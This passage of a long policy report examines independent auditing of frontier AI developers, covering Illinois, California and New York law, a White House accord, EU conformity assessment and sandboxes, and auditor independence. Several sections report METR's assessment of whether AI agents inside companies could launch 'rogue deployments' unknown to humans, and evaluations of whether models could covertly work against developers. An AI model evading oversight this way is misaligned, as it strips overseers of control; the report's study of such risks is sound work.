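| Annual independent audit | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

The first wave contains more provisions, but the two that matter most for audit are in the second. Because of this split, during 2027 large developers must summarise risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to publish such a framework.

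The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company must retain an auditor every year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but it could hire its first auditor late in 2028 and have nothing to publish until well into 2029.

A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules if the state's emergency management agency has designated it as a substitute. The federal document must set incident reporting standards at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, and must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least roughly as strict, so a developer cannot use this route to replace the Illinois audit with a federal rule that requires only disclosure. A developer that chooses the federal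 route and then breaks the federal standard also breaks the Illinois Act. Congress could still override state law altogether.

### California and New York: published frameworks without an audit

Illinois's Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states require large frontier developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

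Suppose a company promises in its framework to test models for cyberattack skills for three weeks, but tests one for only three days. Officials in California or New York would probably find out only through a whistleblower, an incident or their own investigation. In Illinois, an auditor would routinely ask for the test records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

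Under the disclosure model, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency reports must state how far they were involved. But it could truthfully report that they were hardly involved. The Illinois audit may partly fill this gap for California and New York, since officials there can read the published report.

Illinois does not register or license auditors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed controls of this kind. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A legal defence gives companies a reason to seek certification, but also makes a lenient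 certifier more valuable to them. A register is a weaker measure because it records who the auditors are without necessarily establishing their competence.

### The White House accord

At federal level, auditing rests on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of checks that the signatories accepted:

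1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
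4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, a company that hires a friendly auditor, or none, faces no penalty under the accord.

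The accord is also short on detail. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers gives the auditor a right to particular records, rules out financial ties, or requires anyone to publish the results. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board.

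On 3 December the White House announced dates in a statement quoted by CNA (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the fourth layer is softer, as each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting added weight to the agreement but still called it nonbinding.

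The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they allow it to do so a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A good auditor could help the company write better standards, but the auditor would then be checking controls it had helped design, a conflict that independence rules in accounting exist to prevent.

The accord would be unlikely to qualify as a federal substitute in Illinois because its four layers contain no standard for reporting incidents, which Illinois requires. In one respect, though, the accord requires more of auditors. Illinois auditors must establish whether a company followed the Act and its own framework, but a company can fully follow a monitoring procedure that detects nothing. The accord's auditors are supposed to find out whether the controls work.

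### When EU law requires an outside body

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a CV-sorting, exam-scoring or credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and signs a declaration that the system complies. Public authorities can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to read it before the system is sold.

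The Act requires an outside check in two main situations. One concerns biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Because the harmonised standards are late, more providers may need one than legislators expected.

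The other situation is AI in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. The provider then follows the procedure in that product's own law, which may require a notified body. Medical-device law requires one for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The start-up's triage product may therefore need outside assessment only if it legally counts as a medical device. Otherwise the start-up can assess itself, even though the AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk.

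A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the AI Act examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management, has access to the training and testing data, and can run its own tests. It may also inspect the trained model, but only if other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. This partly settles which updates should trigger a new review, though someone still has to decide which modifications are substantial.

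General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. Providers of models that may pose systemic risks can instead sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they meet the Act's rules. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

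The code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories agree to offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, including the chain of thought where there is one. Again, they need not do so for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. This is better access to the model than the Illinois Act expressly provides. But the evaluators test the model rather than audit the company, and they have no general duty to check whether the provider followed its own procedures.

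### Passing an audit with a weak framework

Most of these checks do not assess whether a model is safe. A notified body assesses whether a system meets the requirements of EU law. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed both the legal requirements and its own framework. The accord's auditor tests whether controls work as the company intended. Evaluators under the Code of Practice come closest to assessing safety, but they examine the model and may learn little about how well the company guards it.

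The Illinois audit checks a company against its own promises, so a company that promised very little can pass. For example, two developers might have equally capable models. The first pledges not to release a model that could help a person without scientific training make a known pathogen. The second pledges to withhold a model only if it can design an entirely new pandemic agent with no human help. If both models can help make the known pathogen but cannot design the new agent, the first company must withhold its model and the second may release. Both then receive a report that they substantially complied.

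The stricter company may even face more penalties, because it has made more promises it could break and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for each breach. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to promise less.

The Illinois General Assembly included some protection against empty frameworks. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, which could reveal that a company's safety staff have no authority. None of these requirements sets a minimum for the thresholds.

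Supporters of the framework approach can reply that publication makes weak promises visible. Customers, journalists and rival companies could compare the two pledges and ask the second developer to explain itself. The audit makes such comparisons more useful, because there is little point in comparing promises that companies do not keep. When a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. From 1 January 2029, the state agency must also report every year on frontier model safety, with any recommended changes to the Act, so legislators could eventually make the better companies' practice a minimum for everyone. Legislators might also have chosen badly if they had set strict thresholds at the outset, because no one can yet measure these risks well.

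The reply is reasonable, but it depends on frameworks that outsiders can compare. Malackowski and Malackowski argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that mature assurance professions use measurable criteria and produce results comparable across organisations. They run an AI assurance company and would gain from a larger market, but their point holds. Illinois asks developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, and a company can do that in several pages without giving any figures.

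Comparison between companies can also lower standards. The 30-day rule applies equally to a company that loosens its framework, and the company might publish "our competitors have already released similar models" as its justification. The next auditor would then check the company against the weaker version. The state's first annual report is unlikely to show much of this, because few audits may be public by January 2029. Legislators may not have a full round of audits to draw on until the 2030 report.

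## Who pays the auditor, and have outside audits changed behaviour?

Illinois forbids a developer to tie its auditor's pay to the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to avoid a harsh report. Suppose an audit firm charges $2 million a year and usually keeps a satisfied client for ten years. The firm earns the same $2 million in the first year whether its report is harsh or mild, but a harsh report could cost it the other $18 million if the developer then hires someone else.

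Developers can also choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency, in which case stricter firms lose business. In October 2026, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the auditor's worry after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

The pressure grows if the auditor also sells the client other services. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, so a dispute over the accounts would have put more than the audit fee at risk.

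### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor from those the regulator had certified, and paid the auditor itself. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the plants lost that choice.

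The economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. They picked about half the plants at random and changed the rules there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

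Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The improvement did not come from hiring more honest people, because some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones.

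Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The fall was modest, but few studies of auditing have shown any effect on the harm itself. The researchers introduced central payment and back-checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

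### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge every large frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors from it. Back-checks could work too, if a second team repeated a random tenth of the first team's tests. But two honest teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A mismatch would be weaker evidence of cheating than two very different dust readings from one chimney.

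Assigning auditors at random requires many auditors and many companies to audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers and auditors. If three organisations can audit a model's biological risks and one of them does business with the developer, choosing at random between the other two does little to stop either from getting too close to the developer.

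Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant for exceeding it. Illinois has set no comparable limits for AI models and cannot withdraw a model over an audit finding, so more truthful reports might change less there than in Gujarat.

The largest difference between environmental and AI audits is the auditor's access. An environmental auditor can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, while an AI auditor can usually examine only the models, records and staff that the developer makes available. A better way of paying the auditor does not widen that access.

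### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a much weaker audit requirement. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use software to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the software selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, though the employer might be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

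Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does so. An employer that decides its managers still make the real choices can post nothing, without explaining why. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no software for these decisions, uses software that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

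The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. People seldom know that software rejected them, so few complaints would be expected. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

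Illinois has avoided part of this weakness, because a company cannot easily dispute its revenue and outsiders will therefore know which developers owe an audit. But New York's experience suggests that requiring companies to publish audits achieves little if no official checks for missing ones.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI developers. The closest thing to evidence is a few voluntary assessments, most of them by METR. METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and free usage credits.

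METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to METR, the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than companies had allowed in earlier outside evaluations. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR information on how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

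METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or giving permission. It asked what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

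The four companies had a good deal of control over what the public would learn. METR wrote each one a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without any announcement, so a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen an assessment of only three companies. The companies could not veto the public report itself, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

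METR acknowledges that this affected its work. It needs good relations with the companies, so it pushed back on relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

METR was unpaid, so a central fund like Gujarat's would not have helped here. A developer can still put pressure on an unpaid evaluator by refusing to invite it back. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give auditors in 2028, addresses that pressure more directly than changing who pays.

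METR listed no changes that the four companies had made in response. A smaller project at OpenAI, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, provides better evidence of an effect. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those that affected safeguards it had in use.

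That is the clearest sign so far that outsiders have changed how a frontier developer works, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts of the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had done so.

### The autumn assessment of Anthropic

METR published the results of its August to October round on 5 November 2026. This round covered only Anthropic, unlike the earlier four-company exercise. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speed-up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the researchers disagreed on some points.

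METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This time METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

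McCandlish has a point that applies well beyond this case. The evidence that would best convince the public that AI research is speeding up may also show others how to speed it up. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing that evidence, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the dust readings.

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the next report, in August, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

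METR had read a private version of the August report and could compare it with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, but readers of the public report had no way to know how close the estimates were to 2.

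It is less clear whether any of this changed Anthropic's behaviour. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised new safety and security measures, but he did not present them as a response to METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development while METR was still collecting data, but nothing published so far links his call to METR's work.

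### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. By December both companies had signed contracts, on quite different terms.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They should be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions, talk to staff, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with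 Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty but justifies the payment by the urgency of the work, and thinks that governments or a shared pool should provide the money in the long run. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Its announcement does not settle whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

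On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that an evaluator must not belong to a frontier developer, take payment that depends on its findings, or have other significant business with such companies. Accenture may struggle to meet the last condition, because in December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and help corporate clients adopt it.

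Evaluators that work unpaid can also face doubts about their independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic is in talks with METR about some embedded work, which METR would fund itself.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

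| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second project, on monitoring, is still open |
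| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models; a longer project may follow in 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |

These evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they can't see the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of the staff. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil its promises under the White House accord.

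Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has unusually detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns in interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

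### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn little from interviews if employees are afraid to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood access to internal records for that investigation.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of its intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarises an open letter in which the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that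 the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In statements quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It also referred to a further breach of trust, which it did not describe. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside assessors.

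Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company that opens its systems to evaluators needs rules on who may share what with them. But employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe will probably avoid them all. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later. Even so, all three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

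### Who should choose and pay?

Under pooled funding, each developer pays into a fund and someone else picks the auditor and sets the fee, so the auditor's income doesn't depend on the developer it audits. Anthropic favours this for the long term, though not yet for its own contract. It is hard to decide who should control the fund. If the companies control it, they can withhold money from an auditor they dislike. If a government does, the money may depend on whether the current leadership thinks AI needs auditing.

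Donations are another way to avoid the problem. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. That is still much less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend. Donors can also lose interest, and critics will ask who they are, as METR has found.

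### Who should check the auditors?

Auditing firms have been among the strongest supporters of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an external auditor or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both would gain from rules that shut out cheaper rivals, but the accord does leave auditors' qualifications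 and independence undefined.

Fathom, a non-profit, has proposed a market of independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight evaluators will depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill containing such a scheme that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, one setting up a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

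The Gujarat case should make supporters of accreditation cautious. The regulator had certified the auditors who reported 7% when the truth was 59%. Certification can keep out people who can't take a measurement, but a competent auditor can still report a false number when the client pays for the audit. Licences would help more if the state regularly checked auditors' work and revoked the licences of those who failed.

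Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to register the firms that audit listed companies, inspect samples of their work and punish bad audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes an equivalent for AI, with salaries high enough to attract experts and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. His institute, AVERI, runs pilots but doesn't aim to become a large auditor. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification scheme, and current and former employees of frontier developers. None of the current employees are executives.

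An overseer can also be captured by the industry it oversees, because its inspectors would need to understand frontier models. Many would therefore come from the companies and audit firms they inspect, and hope to return there. Cooling-off periods are the usual remedy. US law in effect makes an accountant wait a year before moving from the audit of a listed company to a job running its finances. A similar rule for AI would make evaluators less inclined to please a future employer. CNA reports that developers fear evaluators will carry their secrets to a rival, and the rule could ease that fear too.

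Brundage suggests safe harbours for auditors who find things that companies don't want to hear. These are legal rules that protect people from being sued if they meet certain conditions. An auditor who reports a serious danger to a regulator in good faith, for example, would not have to fear a lawsuit over a confidentiality clause. The rule would have to exclude careless or malicious disclosure, or developers would have good reason to show auditors less. It would also not cover employees who talk to auditors, so they need whistleblower protection like that in the Illinois Act.

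### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Large developers can afford an audit. Even a $5 million bill would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. Desai worries more about small developers, who might be shut out of the market if customers began to expect an expensive assessment from every supplier. She suggests matching the requirements to the risk. The start-up with the triage product might then pay for tests of how well the product ranks patients, but not for several months of interviews about biological weapons.

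For outside auditors, staff are scarcer than money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Large accounting and consulting firms can supply staff quickly and know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but fewer of their employees know how to find dangerous abilities in a model.

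The shortage makes every other remedy harder. Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them while working for the developers, as Brundage did at OpenAI, so a long cooling-off period would disqualify some of the best candidates. Strict limits on business ties would rule out some of the firms large enough to do the work. Brundage wants demand for audits to grow, but not so fast that auditors produce many poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

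## How does an EU regulatory sandbox work, from application to exit?

A start-up that cannot afford months of an auditor's time may be able to get free help from a public authority through a regulatory sandbox. Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. Legislators postponed the deadline by a year in the 2026 amendments.

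Articles 57 to 61 of the Act set out the scheme, and the Commission added common procedures in Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the December 2025 draft, shows the procedure article by article. The Commission changed parts of the draft before adopting it, including the rule on fees, so details found only in the draft may differ in the final law.

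### Applying for a place

Suppose the start-up has built its triage product but not yet sold it. Sandboxes accept only systems that are not yet on the market or that the provider is about to change substantially. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report, confirms that the Commission kept this condition in the final regulation. The start-up can apply together with a hospital willing to host a test.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a place. The authority also considers how many projects it can supervise, and it compares applicants on five points:

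- whether the company faces a real legal or practical difficulty, such as an unclear rule or the lack of anywhere to test
- how much the authority and the wider sector would learn
- the benefit to the public
- how mature the proposal is
- how new the system is, or how new its use or safeguards are

The start-up would probably do well because it is unclear whether its product legally counts as a medical device, and many other companies would benefit from the answer. A company with the tenth CV-sorting program of the same design would do worse, even if its program were more likely to treat people unfairly. The authority is choosing projects that raise useful legal questions, so it will not necessarily supervise the riskiest systems.

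Small and medium-sized firms with an office or branch in the EU get priority if they meet the criteria. They pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance. Public bodies get the same terms. The authority may charge larger companies the actual cost of its services. The draft's wording was looser, allowing a fee "proportionate to the costs incurred".

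Under Article 58 of the Act, the authority has three months to decide on an application. An applicant can appeal against the outcome of the selection or a finding that it is ineligible. It has a right to be heard, to see its file and to receive reasons, but the appeal follows national law.

The timetable is tight for anyone who waits for the last sandboxes to open. A start-up that applied on 2 August 2027 might hear back on 2 November, and could hardly finish a project in the month before the Act's duties for sensitive high-risk uses begin. It could instead skip the sandbox, start selling in November and benefit from the transitional rule for systems already on the market.

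### The sandbox plan

Once the authority has accepted the start-up, the two sides agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft requires the plan to cover the aims and scope of the work, the legal requirements under examination, any use of personal data and an end date. Where the risks call for it, the plan must also include safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. The start-up's plan might read as follows:

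- The project will find out whether the software underrates the urgency of heart attacks in women.
- The authority will advise on whether the product is a medical device, and on the Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight.
- For three months, the software will rank patients from old hospital records.
- For the next six months, it will rank arriving patients at one hospital, after a nurse has made her own ranking.
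- If the software puts a patient with a life-threatening condition in the lowest category, the start-up will tell the authority the same day.

Authorities must use common EU templates for these documents and may adapt them only where a project strictly needs it. The templates are meant to let an authority in Portugal rely on results from Finland. The Act sets no maximum length for a project, but the length has to suit the project's complexity. Under the draft, the two sides could agree to an extension no later than 30 days before the project was due to end.

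During the project, the authority explains what the law requires, helps identify risks and checks whether the safeguards work. It may bring in a notified body, which learns about the product before having to assess it. The authority also keeps records of the work and can ask for more information.

A company gets more from this than from an ordinary inspection because it can ask questions before it has broken a rule. But the authority may later have to judge a product that its own staff helped to shape. The auditors under the White House accord could face a similar conflict, although a sandbox authority earns no repeat fees from a satisfied company.

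The triage software handles health records, so the data protection authority must also take part and supervise that side of the project. Its involvement affects which fines the start-up can avoid.

### Reusing old patient records

Data protection law restricts how a hospital can use records it collected to treat people. Article 59 of the AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse such data to develop, train and test a system. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health care, the environment, transport safety or public services. A triage product could qualify, but a private employer's CV-sorting program probably could not.

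The start-up must also need the records to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. Suppose it wants to compare how the software ranks men and women. A table of ages, symptoms and outcomes with the names removed might be enough, in which case it can't use the permission. It has a better case for using the nurses' free-text notes, which are hard to anonymise because a single unusual detail can identify a patient.

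The start-up must then keep the records in a separate, protected computing environment that only authorised people can access. It must watch for high risks to the people in the records and be able to stop the work. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with outsiders. It must delete the records when the project ends or their retention period runs out, whichever comes first. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

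Article 59 also forbids any use of the data that leads to decisions about the people in it. For example, this protects a former patient from an insurer who learns that the software rated her a poor risk. Read literally, the ban also applies when the software finds signs of a missed heart condition in last year's notes, so the hospital would need another legal ground for calling that patient back.

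### Testing on arriving patients

The Act exempts most laboratory research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it regulates tests of high-risk systems on real people. A provider can run these tests under its sandbox plan, or outside a sandbox under Article 60.

Outside a sandbox, the start-up writes a testing plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, the start-up may treat the test as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The start-up must register the test in an EU database. The test may last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by up to six more if it first explains to the authority why.

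Inside a sandbox, the conditions are much the same, and the authority checks them as part of its supervision. But Article 76 allows the authority to waive the time limit and the specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The second waiver is harder to justify in an emergency department.

| | Outside a sandbox | Inside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
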